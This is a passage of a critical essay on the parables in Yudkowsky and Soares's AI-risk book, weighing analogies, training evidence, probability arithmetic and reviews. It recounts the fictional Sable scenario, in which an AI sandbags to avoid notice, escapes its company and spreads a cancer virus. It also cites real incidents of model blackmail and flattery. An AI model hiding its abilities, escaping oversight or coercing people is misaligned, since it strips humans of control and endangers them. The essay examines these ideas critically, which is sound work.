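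Whether the aliens had to guess wrong is less clear. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist named Simplicia and a pessimist named Doomimir, Simplicia thinks that aliens who studied early humans could have predicted their descendants' interest in sex, sugar and fun. Doomimir agrees that sane aliens could have done so. He says they could also predict that chatbots will care about three things that have no English translation.

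Simplicia is probably right about the broad desires. Ice cream would have been hard to foresee, but an alien who noticed that early humans liked sweet and fatty food would have been roughly right. Yudkowsky and Soares decided what their aliens would fail to notice, so the parable cannot show how hard the prediction was. But the history of human desires is real, and it refutes the idea that selecting for one thing always produces a mind that wants that thing.

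### Genes, brains and dogs

Critics mostly accept the analogy's account of evolution but deny that AI training works in the same way. AI models are usually trained by *gradient descent*, in which a computer measures a model's errors and repeatedly adjusts all its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce those errors. Barnett and his co-authors point out that natural selection cannot adjust the brain directly like this. It can only act on the genome, which holds much less information than the brain and nothing that a person learns during life.

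A rough calculation shows how coarse this control is. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Even if the whole genome described only those connections, it would have about one bit for every 17,000 of them. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every parameter in the model directly.

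Barnett and his co-authors therefore prefer to compare training with learning within a person's lifetime. Someone who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably agree, so in their view "you do get what you train for". The example is less comforting given that the medieval Church taught that such lending was a sin, and Christian merchants found ingenious ways to hide the interest in currency exchanges. Many of them presumably believed the teaching but did not follow it when there was money to be made.

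The difference in precision makes gradient descent much better at producing exact behaviour, but it does not help separate the truthful AI from the AI that pleases graders. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter to reduce errors on the training examples, and neither AI makes errors on those examples. To separate them, the company needs examples in which telling the truth and pleasing the grader lead to different answers.

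Trainers can add such examples, and evolution could not. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope argues that selection could not punish people for wanting ice cream because there was none in the ancestral environment, whereas researchers can punish an AI for unwanted behaviour. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, adds that evolution did not have to produce something useful that complied with European law, and that no engineer ever paused it to check its progress, try some clever test cases and make changes.

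Animal breeders have some of these advantages, so *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes dogs as a closer match. Like AI developers, breeders choose both the environment and the traits they reward. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of those that do were bred for aggression.

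Even this friendlier comparison is alarming, because a superintelligent dog might love its owner and still decide that it could design a better one. It could then fill the world with happy dogs and perfect artificial owners, and have no further use for people. The essay answers that breeders would have time to select for better motives as the dogs became cleverer.

Doomimir also gives less fanciful examples of what can go wrong. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, they got insects that ate larvae, although they might have expected insects that bred less. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got hens that bullied their neighbours into laying fewer. Simplicia replies that these results surprise only people who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for. That is true, but it is much easier to identify the trait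 you were selecting for after you see the results. Breeders who wanted dogs with flat faces also got pugs that struggle to breathe, which they did not want.

Gradient descent has further advantages over breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation or combination of genes. A language model can learn what people would like in a companion and describe it at length, while no dog's genome contains that concept. Simplicia notes that nobody could breed an animal to speak perfect English. She thinks AI developers can supply billions of examples of the right response, which leaves far less room for strange desires than evolution did with its single measure of success.

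Doomimir accepts that training sometimes produces just what the trainer wanted. A short program that does a certain kind of arithmetic correctly on every number up to a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) will probably do it correctly on larger numbers too. But he thinks human values are a far smaller target. If a future that people can survive requires 100 correct bits in an AI's goals, a random set of goals has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of getting them all right, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Making chatbots behave more like people may supply only a few of those bits. Simplicia doubts that the target is so small, arguing that a reconstruction of a lost Shakespeare play might keep most of the play's value even if some lines were wrong. Neither has a way to measure how many bits are necessary.

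Defenders of the evolution analogy can also make their case without evolution. A contributor to *Natural selection vs gradient descent* argues that evolution is only one example of the general point that a system trained on a reward will not necessarily adopt that reward as its goal, or even know what it is. In a comment there, Charlie Steiner adds that future AIs may do a lot of learning about how to learn, in which case evolution might be a better analogy for them than human learning is.

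This general point is correct, but it is much weaker than the book's conclusion. "Not necessarily" is compatible with training that works nearly every time. To conclude that a superintelligence would kill everyone, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that training usually fails in a way that matters, and natural selection is so different from training that it gives only weak evidence about how often that will happen.

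### What training has instilled so far

Researchers can now study what happens when they try to instil values in an AI, as Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic did with older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They first trained a model directly on cases like the fictional dilemmas in a test. Its score on that test improved, but it did no better in separate audits of its behaviour. One would expect this from the evolution analogy, since the model learned to do well on what the trainers measured.

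Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas worked much better. It cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from resisting temptation. It also helped to train models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs that behave well. The trainers' choice of material made a large difference, as we would expect from the comparison with breeding.

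Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This weakens the hope that a well-behaved model will stay that way in new situations, but it does not confirm the whole analogy. Humans ended up with strong desires that they pursue everywhere, often in ways that make them less likely to pass on their genes. A model whose good behaviour fails to carry over may have no strong desires, only a collection of separate habits.

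Yudkowsky and Soares think that earlier incidents support their view. In the supplement, they list six kinds, including Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT starting to flatter users after an update. They present these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and his co-authors answer that every item is recognisably human, and that even the name "MechaHitler" refers to a real person.

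They are right that "alien" is a poor description. But the developers presumably did not want this kind of blackmail or flattery, so the incidents still show that training can produce behavior developers didn't intend. A reader of their essay made the related point that a single human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous, because people can have bad preferences too.

Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about what it wants, because its developers trained it "over and over and over" until it sounded friendly. Barnett and his co-authors compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. That suspicion is silly because we know a lot about colleagues, including that they rarely poison anyone. We know much less about what goes on inside a language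 model, and nobody selected the colleague from thousands of candidates for seeming generous. Still, the possibility of a hidden motive is not evidence that one exists, and millions of ordinary conversations with AIs should count as some evidence against it.

### The Aztecs

The parable in the sixth chapter is about how a superintelligence would kill people if it wanted them out of the way. Many readers ask this, and they feel safer if they can think of a defense against each method. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with Aztecs who face weapons they have never heard of. A cannon could kill an Aztec who saw Spanish ships off the coast in 1519, even though he could not have described one.

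An outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it when many paths lead to the same place. Almost anyone who plays chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can confidently predict that they will lose without predicting a single move. Somebody who could predict all its moves would be as good as Stockfish. The supplement *Resources for Part II* makes the same point about the Sable story, which it says is not a prediction.

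The chess prediction is safe because people have a long record of losing to Stockfish. The Aztecs had no record of fighting Spaniards, and a sensible observer on the beach would not have concluded from a few ships that an empire was about to fall. The parable feels convincing because readers already know who won. Kraus quotes another of the book's comparisons, which likens humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 fighting a modern army. Readers know how large that gap is, too. Nobody knows how large the gap between people and a superintelligence would be, or how quickly a superintelligence would turn its intelligence into weapons.

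The actual conquest was also less one-sided than the parable suggests. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 with heavy losses. When he took the city the following year, he had many thousands of Indigenous allies, especially from Tlaxcala, and smallpox had already killed a large part of the population, including the emperor. This history strengthens the parable in one way, since neither side understood smallpox, which was deadlier than any weapon. But it shows that better weapons did not win the war by themselves.

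Allies matter in the case of AI too. Kraus suggests that a superintelligence might have to defeat billions of other capable AIs as well as billions of people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people couldn't steer those AIs, which could work together and leave humanity out. Tlaxcala's decision to join the Spanish against the Aztecs also counts against the hope that weaker parties will unite against a newcomer.

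### Were alchemists really like that?

In their eleventh chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss researchers who are optimistic about alignment. They write that these researchers sound like alchemists proclaiming "their grand philosophical principles about how to turn lead into gold", not like engineers who respect a problem and know what they are doing.

Collier says in a footnote that Yudkowsky and Soares get alchemists wrong. Early modern alchemical texts are "painfully specific and process oriented", with more laboratory notes than grand theory. She sees no important difference in tone between Isaac Newton's writing on alchemy and his writing on physics. Some of the alchemical writing sounds florid now, but so does other scientific prose of the period.

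Whether the mistake matters depends on what the comparison is meant to show. If the argument is that grand talk shows that a field doesn't know what it is doing, the mistake defeats it. Alchemists wrote careful, practical notes and failed anyway, so readers cannot judge a field by how its members sound. Alignment researchers who write precisely may understand their work no better.

*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page of the online supplement, has a version of the comparison that Collier's correction doesn't undermine. It says alchemy failed because nobody had a theory of what gold is. If alchemists in the year 1100 had proposed half a dozen plans for making gold, all would have failed, and having six plans would have been no better than having one. Modern physicists can turn tiny amounts of lead into gold because they understand atoms. This argument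 doesn't depend on how alchemists wrote, and the correction even supports it by showing that careful work was not enough without the theory.

The page adds that doctors who believed in the four humours could not have cured rabies, whatever they tried, whereas doctors today can easily prevent it soon after a bite. But Louis Pasteur first gave a person his rabies vaccine in 1885, before anyone had identified a virus. He had no adequate theory of the disease and succeeded after many experiments on animals. An immature field can sometimes solve its problem if it can fail and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI developers can't, so the comparison with alchemy depends on their claim that humanity gets only one try.

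Their best example on this page is a true story. OceanGate, a company that took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic, fitted its submersible with sensors to monitor the carbon-fibre hull. In 2018 its director of marine operations warned that the hull could fail within milliseconds and that monitoring would not be enough. The company fired him. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull, but nobody at OceanGate treated this as an emergency. After several more dives, the vessel imploded in June 2023 and killed everyone aboard.

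The story shows that measurements are of little use to people who don't know which readings are dangerous, and since it really happened, nobody can accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making up the outcome. They also point out that AI is worse in one respect, because outside experts understood submersibles well enough to predict the failure and explain it afterwards, but no one understands AI that well. On the other hand, a hull fails all at once, whereas Barnett and his co-authors expect AI to go wrong in stages.

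The tenth chapter also draws its comparisons from real cases. According to Kraus, defects in a space probe often appear only after launch, a nuclear reaction can grow faster than people can respond, and computer security has to hold against an intelligent attacker. He thinks such analogies are informative but can mislead when the technology has no clear precedent. For instance, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons. Kraus replies that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while AI has so far developed largely from fairly harmless chat assistants.

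### Do the parables hide the premises?

Barnett and his co-authors say they found the book hard to answer because it is "more of an extended metaphor than an argument". In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares do not set out their premises cleanly, so a critic who attacks a parable can always be told that it meant something else. Barnett and his co-authors compare the method to theology, with its allegories and its theories about beings that nobody has observed. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a similar complaint about "a daisy chain of thought experiments, unexamined premises".

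A commenter on the essay by Barnett and his co-authors replies that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic. If the dangerous behaviour appears only in very capable systems, nobody can reasonably demand to see it first in weak ones. The commenter adds that when researchers do produce such behaviour in a laboratory, people call the experiment artificial, even if the researchers only wanted to show that the behaviour was possible.

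This is a fair defence of reasoning about things that have not happened yet. But a logical argument is only as good as its premises, so its defenders have even more reason to state them. Without the stories, the book's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many different sets of goals would make an AI behave well during training.
2. Present methods do not reliably produce the set that the developers intended.
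3. A superintelligence would meet new situations, in which different goals lead to different actions.
4. With most of the unintended goals, it would have no reason to keep people alive and some reason to use what they need.
5. By then, people would be unable to stop it or change its goals.

The parables are easy to match to the list. The two aliens support the first three premises, the stones in the nest support the fourth, and the Aztecs support the fifth. The alchemists are meant to persuade readers that nobody will fix the problem in the second premise in time. Barnett and his co-authors are therefore wrong if they mean that the book has no identifiable argument. They have a better case against the way the book tells it, because a reader enjoying the aliens may not notice how much depends on the word "reliably".

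Listing the premises also makes disagreement about the argument more useful. Few people would deny the first and third. Someone who gave each of the other three an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all three are true at about 51%. A 51% chance of human extinction would be terrifying, but it is far from the certainty in the book's title, for which Yudkowsky and Soares need all three premises to be almost certainly true.

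The commenter's defence also fits some premises better than others. The second concerns present methods, so experiments like those of Kutasov and colleagues can count for or against it now, and Barnett and his co-authors are right to ask why the chapter includes almost none. The fourth has to be judged mostly by reasoning, although finding that models have goals close to human ones would matter a great deal. The fifth is the hardest to test, since a direct test would require an AI that people might be unable to stop.

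## Does a detailed scenario make the danger seem more likely than it is?

Nobody can safely test whether people could stop a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares spend the three middle chapters of their book on a story in which people fail to. AI in Context made a 40-minute video version of the story and lists many of its details in a comparison of the video and the book. In the story, Galvanic, the invented company that trained Mink, has a new model called Sable. Sable has a long-term memory, thinks mostly in long strings of numbers instead of English, and performs better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic has it work on a set of math problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 AI chips, and it produces over a trillion strings of numbers. If each were worth one English word, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think as much.

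Training has given Sable preferences that Galvanic never intended, and Sable works out that it could satisfy them better outside the company's control. It solves a few of the problems but holds back from proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, because a proof would attract attention. It then escapes from Galvanic and quietly gathers resources. Eventually it releases a virus that seems mild but causes many kinds of cancer, and people need Sable's help to cure them. Sable makes itself vastly more intelligent only near the end, after people have lost control, and nobody survives.

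Yudkowsky and Soares explain in their online supplement, under *Why did you pick this setup?*, that they meant the story to tie together the arguments from the first part of the book, not to give an exact picture of the future. They add that for some people the danger "feels a lot more real" once they imagine one particular path to ruin. In the supplement's index to *Part II*, they say they chose the setup because it's "plausible and easy to write". Under *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they say they also chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events. If Galvanic had instead told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, the story could have skipped most of the middle.

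Yudkowsky and Soares try to keep readers from focusing on any single trick. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at many points Sable tries several tactics, and the narrator says that one of them works and that it doesn't matter which. Another review, *IABIED and Memetic Engineering*, suggests that they may have been thinking of critics who would show that one method could not work and conclude that there was no danger.

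### Linda and the forecasters

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman investigated why detail can make a story more believable. They described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option.

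That answer must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If five in a hundred women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and four of those five are feminists, then the probability that Linda is a bank teller is 5%, and the probability that she is a feminist bank teller is 4%. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even then, 57% made the mistake.

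Another of their experiments is closer to AI scenarios. In 1982 they questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Adding the invasion can only make the prediction less likely. But the invasion gives the suspension a cause, and the forecasters rated the longer story more than three times as probable.

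Tversky and Kahneman also found that when people count cases instead of estimating percentages, they are less likely to rate a detailed case as more common than a broader one that includes it. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many men out of 100, only 25% did. A reader of the Sable story can count cases too, by imagining 100 futures in which somebody builds a superintelligence. The reader can first estimate how many end with humanity dying out after a company like Galvanic loses control of a model that spreads a cancer-causing virus, and then how many end with humanity dying out by any means. The second number can't be smaller than the first, and it is the one that Yudkowsky and Soares care about.

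### Ten steps and twenty routes

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the story makes a statistical error. Mowshowitz quotes his objection in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a response to several reviews. In Marcus's summary, the AIs decide to build biological weapons, they blackmail everyone in their way, everyone gives in, and the authorities notice none of it. He argues that stringing together such improbable events produces "really long odds".

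The odds can be long even if every step is likely. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and that success at one step makes no difference to the others. The chance that all ten succeed is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A reader who nods along at every step should still expect the plan to fail about two times in three.

Mowshowitz replies that Sable isn't following a chain that breaks at the first failure. It tries different actions, keeps backup options and expects many of its moves not to work. For a plan like that, the better sum is the chance that at least one of many routes succeeds. With twenty independent routes, each with only a 5% chance, it is

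1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

An outcome can therefore be likely even if each story of how it happens is unlikely. The same arithmetic explains why a story might list several tactics. If Sable has six ways to get past one obstacle, each with a 30% chance of working, its chance of getting past is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%.

Both sums assume independence, and both can change enormously without it:

| | All succeed or fail together | Independent | As little overlap as possible |
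|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 90%, all needed | 90% | 35% | 0% |
| Twenty routes at 5%, one needed | 5% | 64% | 100% |

In the last column, exactly one of the ten steps fails every time, and exactly one of the twenty routes works every time.

Real steps and routes are probably closer to the first column, because the AI's ability affects all of them. This makes the whole chain of steps more likely to succeed than Marcus's objection suggests. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the AI is strong enough to manage each step 99% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is weak and manages each step only 54% of the time. The average for each step is still 90%, but the chance of completing all ten rises from 35% to about 72%.

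The same dependence weakens the reply about many routes. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that an AI could beat humanity at all, but that if it could, each of the twenty routes would have a 50% chance of working. Each route then has a 5% chance overall, as before, but the chance that at least one works is just under 10%, and adding more routes will never push it above 10%. Failed attempts can also make later ones harder. Marcus expects people to fight back after a failed first attack, and a reported blackmail attempt would put everyone on guard.

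Mowshowitz identifies three hard steps in the story. The many copies of Sable have to work together toward one goal, Sable has to gain a substantial lead over other AIs, and people have to fail to mount a coordinated response. He expects that plenty of people would suspect something but that it would hardly matter. But the lists of tactics do little to make the first two steps more likely, because every tactic depends on them. If each of the three steps had an independent 70% chance, the whole plan would have at most about a 34% chance of success, however many tactics Sable had.

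A good outcome may also need several things to go right, so optimistic scenarios can be unlikely too. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against the philosopher William MacAskill that if nobody can be more than 90% confident in all the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence, the race has at least a 10% chance of ending in ruin. MacAskill answered that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin. He is right about that, though 10% would be an appalling risk to take with everyone's life. Mowshowitz uses the term "conjunction fallacy fallacy" for the opposite of the mistake people make in the Linda problem. Someone commits it by finding a doubtful step in one dangerous scenario and deciding that things will probably be fine.

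Yudkowsky and Soares say they would have liked to tell ten stories, or a hundred, to show how many paths lead to ruin and how narrow the paths to a good future are. This would extend the point of their Aztec parable, that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. But a hundred stories by the same two writers would not show that most paths end in ruin, since they would choose which paths to describe and how each one ended. It would be more informative to ask people who expect a good future to write their own detailed stories, and then check where those stories depend on luck.

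### Good-story bias and fictional evidence

Bostrom described good-story bias in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Much of what people hear about the future comes from films and novels, so they may find a scenario realistic only because it resembles the ones they have seen. He asked when anyone had last watched a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct and nothing replaces it. Such an extinction may be much more probable than a war in which heroes drive back an army of robots, but it would make a dull film. He advised readers to give more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones.

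Bostrom explained the idea again to Fitch. He said that a good story typically has human-like characters who face a series of escalating challenges. Their problems make sense to an audience and may get solved, "but not too quickly", and individuals have a large influence on what happens. He made clear that he did not mean a bias toward happy endings. The bias doesn't necessarily make people overestimate the danger from AI. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom thought that correcting for it might raise the estimated probability of existential risks as a group, because sudden and undramatic disasters get so little attention.

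Yudkowsky built on the paper in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he brought up advanced AI, people often asked whether he meant something like the *Terminator* films. He complained that they then reasoned from the films as if the events in them had really happened. Even someone who knows that a film is invented may start from its version of events and adjust too little, or rely on it instead of thinking the question through.

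Yudkowsky also argued that no story can be a proper forecast, because a forecaster spreads probability over many possibilities and a storyteller has to pick one. He illustrated this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword (30% probability), an iron crowbar (20%) or a mysterious black discus (45%) aboard an alien spacecraft.

Eighteen years later, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a story that does something similar in earnest. When the narrator lists several tactics and refuses to say which one works, the plot briefly stops being a single line of events. This is the best evidence that Yudkowsky remembered his own warning. He and Soares also label the story as an illustration and put their arguments in other chapters, so they avoid the fallacy of offering Sable as evidence. Bostrom's sparrow fable is even less open to this charge, because it has no ending and is unlikely to be mistaken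 for a forecast.

But the story does show several signs of good-story bias. Sable is a single character with a plan, and it meets one obstacle after another. The supplement says that Galvanic is fairly careful in order "to provide a challenge to Sable", as a thriller plot would require. Mowshowitz thinks people would probably put AIs in charge of everything straight away, with almost no safeguards and no crisis. If he is right, Yudkowsky and Soares chose an exciting course of events over a duller, more likely one.

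Their best defence is that the obstacles make their case harder to argue. Many readers would dismiss a story in which people hand over control, because they can't believe anyone would be so foolish. If Sable can win against a careful company, it could presumably win against a careless one. But this defence works only if the story gives good reasons for each of Sable's successes, since a writer can make a character overcome any obstacle.

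Wanting to make the danger feel real is harder to defend. Vividness led the forecasters astray in 1982, and Yudkowsky knows that research well. He could answer that a vivid story helps readers who had never imagined extinction by AI. That may be true, but the story would add just as much to the fears of readers who were already too worried.

### The quarrel over Sable

The Sable chapters divided even readers who shared the book's fears. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025, takes the risk seriously, although he counts himself among those seeking the "least-bad incremental solutions". According to Mowshowitz, he worried that the scenario sounded like dramatic science fiction and relied too much on parallel scaling, the technique that makes Sable cleverer when it runs on more machines.

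Mowshowitz answered that most of the details don't matter to the argument, and that Google DeepMind's Deep Think already showed signs of parallel scaling. The video by AI in Context gives a better answer by leaving parallel scaling out. Its Sable reasons in ordinary text, like most current models, and runs as many separate copies instead of one unified mind. The story still ends in disaster, and the video's makers conclude that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to cause one. They changed one detail of the scenario, or turned one of Hofstadter's knobs, but they also wrote the ending, so the video is limited evidence that the detail doesn't matter.

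Collier made a related complaint in comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She withdrew her earlier claim that the book depends on the most extreme kind of takeoff, but maintained that its scenario needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI with general human-level ability and the systems before it. Mowshowitz objects that Sable does not undergo explosive self-improvement before it wins. Both are right about the plot. Sable wins before it redesigns itself, but a new training method has already made it so different from earlier models that Galvanic's experience with them is a poor guide to it.

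Darren McKee had hoped to recommend the Sable chapters because his own introduction to AI risk for general readers has no scenario, but they disappointed him. He argued that too many people already think of AI risk as science fiction, so an account of how it might happen should look as little like a story as possible. He wanted one that began with real events, moved on to likely near-future developments and then set out a range of outcomes. He also acknowledged that people ask how the disaster would happen when there is no scenario, but pick out an unlikely detail and ignore the larger point when they are given one.

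*IABIED and Memetic Engineering* agrees with Alexander that the scenario is the weakest part of the book but doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares could have left it out. It argues that fiction reaches people's intuitions in a way explicit argument mostly can't, and that any story about AI will sound like science fiction because "sci-fi got here first". In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher whom the book did not persuade, still called its first two parts, including the Sable scenario, the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience.

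Some readers need a concrete explanation of how a superintelligence could defeat humanity. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper recommends the book to people who doubt that it could. She never doubted it herself, because she has children. A five-year-old who has been playing with superglue is astounded when a parent works out what happened from the pool on the floor, the glue on the child's hands and the gap in the garage. Piper thinks a superintelligence would see through human plans to trick or imprison it about as easily. Her comparison explains why people might fail to foresee their defeat, without details such as a virus or a company that critics could dispute. But it doesn't tell readers what a program on a computer could physically do.

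Retellings easily leave out the story's alternative paths. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* sums up the plot in one sentence, saying that Sable kills off humanity with "a lab-engineered form of mega–cancer". This is accurate, but it omits the tactics that failed and the ones Sable never needed. Anyone who knows the story only from such a summary will judge the one path that Yudkowsky and Soares told readers not to take literally.

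### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, an online scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, makes a bolder claim. Scott Alexander, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and their co-authors offered it as their best guess about what would happen. It follows an invented company called OpenBrain, almost month by month, as its AIs take over more and more of its AI research. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company races on and its AIs eventually kill everyone, and in the other, it slows down and humanity survives.

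Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called the scenario masterful "as an exercise in rendering things vivid", but it reminded him of the Linda problem. He complained that it gave no estimates of how likely other scenarios were, and suspected that it had started from a nightmare and not from a calculation. This is partly unfair, since the scenario has two endings and was accompanied by separate forecasts of things like timing and computing power. But his main point stands, because forecasts for the separate parts do not give a probability for the whole sequence, which must be much lower than that of any part.

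Collier preferred *AI 2027* to Sable because the people in it fail for plausible human reasons, such as fear of losing a race, whereas Galvanic faces an AI that changes overnight. Sable's story also gives no dates, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when anything will happen. In *AI 2027*, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers arrives in March 2027, so readers can soon compare that prediction with events. Even if events matched the scenario perfectly until late 2027, readers would not know whether to expect extinction, because its two endings diverge only then.

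## What did reviewers and readers make of the stories?

Readers can check *AI 2027* against the dates it gives, but a fable's success depends entirely on how readers respond to it. The fullest record of such responses is for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which drew comment from professional critics, people already worried about AI, and newcomers. The commenter's background matters because someone who has feared AI for ten years can say whether a parable is clear but has to guess whether it would worry anyone else.

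### The earlier books

Bostrom's sparrows seem to have made less of an impression than his paperclips. Four people who wrote about Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book mentioned the paperclip machine, and none mentioned the fable of the sparrows and the owl. Andrew Miller, in his newsletter Changing Lanes, was surprised that Yudkowsky and Soares had left the machine out. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, used it to sum up what Yudkowsky fears.

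The third, a social scientist who writes as dvd, said in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* that existential risk from AI had seemed exotic and far-fetched because dvd associated it mainly with the paperclip maximiser. dvd had imagined somebody building one on purpose, and the book made the danger seem more plausible to dvd by tracing it to recklessness. But nobody in Bostrom's story intends the disaster either, so dvd had picked up the story's image without its argument.

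The fourth, Manny, who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Goodreads, recalled that the paperclip story had disturbed him and that he had taken it very seriously. He changed his mind in 2023, after a few hours with an early version of ChatGPT. It could not add reliably, but he thought it understood ethical reasoning well. He acknowledges the objection that a machine may only appear to behave ethically, and answers that nobody can see inside other people's heads either. His review is the clearest testimony here that one of these stories changed someone's mind, though the change lasted only until he used ChatGPT.

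Tegmark's prelude had many reviewers, who disagreed about whether it was a forecast, a warning or good news. Russell's comparisons are short enough for readers to reuse. In the comments on *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, one reader used his asteroid comparison to argue that people should prepare for superintelligence even if it is fifty years away. Another, who had been a programmer at the time of the Y2K bug, expected "a depressing level of actual action". The industry could have foreseen that problem in the 1960s but did most of the repairs in 1999. A third comment raised acid rain and the ozone layer, which people addressed without a clear deadline. Nobody disputed the comparison itself. The one-sentence story was a modest success because it gave readers something definite to argue about.

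### Professional critics

Reviewers in several newspapers and magazines criticized the parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Stephen Marche of The New York Times called them "weird, unhelpful parables" in a passage reprinted on Book Marks' page for the book. Grace Byron wrote in The Washington Post that they "sometimes read like gibberish" and talk both down and up to the reader. In the same review, part of which the Las Vegas Review-Journal ran as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, she found the "absurdist fables too plentiful". A longer extract on Book Marks includes her criticism that Yudkowsky and Soares repeat themselves and sometimes lose track of their point.

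James Ball, in The Spectator, thought the parables had "all the verve and depth of a school play about road safety". He retells one in which each god has made a species and wants it to dominate the rest. Two million years ago, an obscure ape god announces that he has already won, though he will need a few more moves. The others are baffled, since the smallpox god can kill humans and scorpions can poison them, but the ape god is right because his creatures have begun to think.

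The gods in this parable are invented, but humans did come to dominate other species, so it has a stronger factual basis than the parable of the alien birds and their stones. It shares a weakness with the Aztec story, because every reader already knows who won.

Ball also noticed that in the parables "sceptics scoff at the wiser, alarmist character shortly before they die horribly". This is the most useful criticism in his review, because readers who doubt AI risk will see themselves in the scoffers and may resent the comparison. Bostrom also mocks the complacent sparrows, but his fable ends before anyone finds out whether Scronkfinkle was right.

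Watkins, in the New Statesman, was at least as hostile, and denied that Yudkowsky was a serious person. Yet he thought the three chapters about Sable were the best in the book, better than those in which Yudkowsky and Soares address the reader directly. He also described Sable as an AI that "becomes conscious". Yudkowsky and Soares say that superintelligence does not require consciousness, so Watkins was adding a familiar idea from science fiction.

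Other critics were much kinder. Kirkus Reviews, in its notice of the book, credited the scenarios with "making the unimaginable feel real". Wikipedia's article on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* collects many more verdicts, and Publishers Weekly's review of the book belongs with them. They are easier to compare when the writing and the argument have separate columns:

| Reviewer | On the writing | On the argument |
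|---|---|---|
| Tom Whipple, The Times | Engaging, at times like a thriller | Credible, though he hopes it is wrong |
| David Shariatmadari, The Guardian | Clear | Hard to swallow, but everyone should read it |
| Ian Leslie, The Observer | "A lot of fun" | Not convinced that superintelligence is close or would probably end humanity |
| Jacob Aron, New Scientist | "Extremely readable" | "Fatally flawed" |
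| Gary Marcus, The Times Literary Supplement | Entertaining | "Deeply flawed" |
| Publishers Weekly | Some parables and analogies work less well than others | A frightening warning that deserves attention, with few opposing views |
| Adam Becker, The Atlantic | Rambling and condescending | "Just wrong" |

Leslie, Aron and Marcus all enjoyed the book but rejected its conclusion, so a critic's praise for the storytelling does not necessarily mean that the critic was persuaded at all. Most of these verdicts concern the whole book. Only Publishers Weekly separates good parables from bad ones, and it does not say which are which. Steven Levy of Wired came closest to describing how the stories affected him. He instinctively felt that the scenarios were too bizarre to be true, but he could not be sure that they were wrong.

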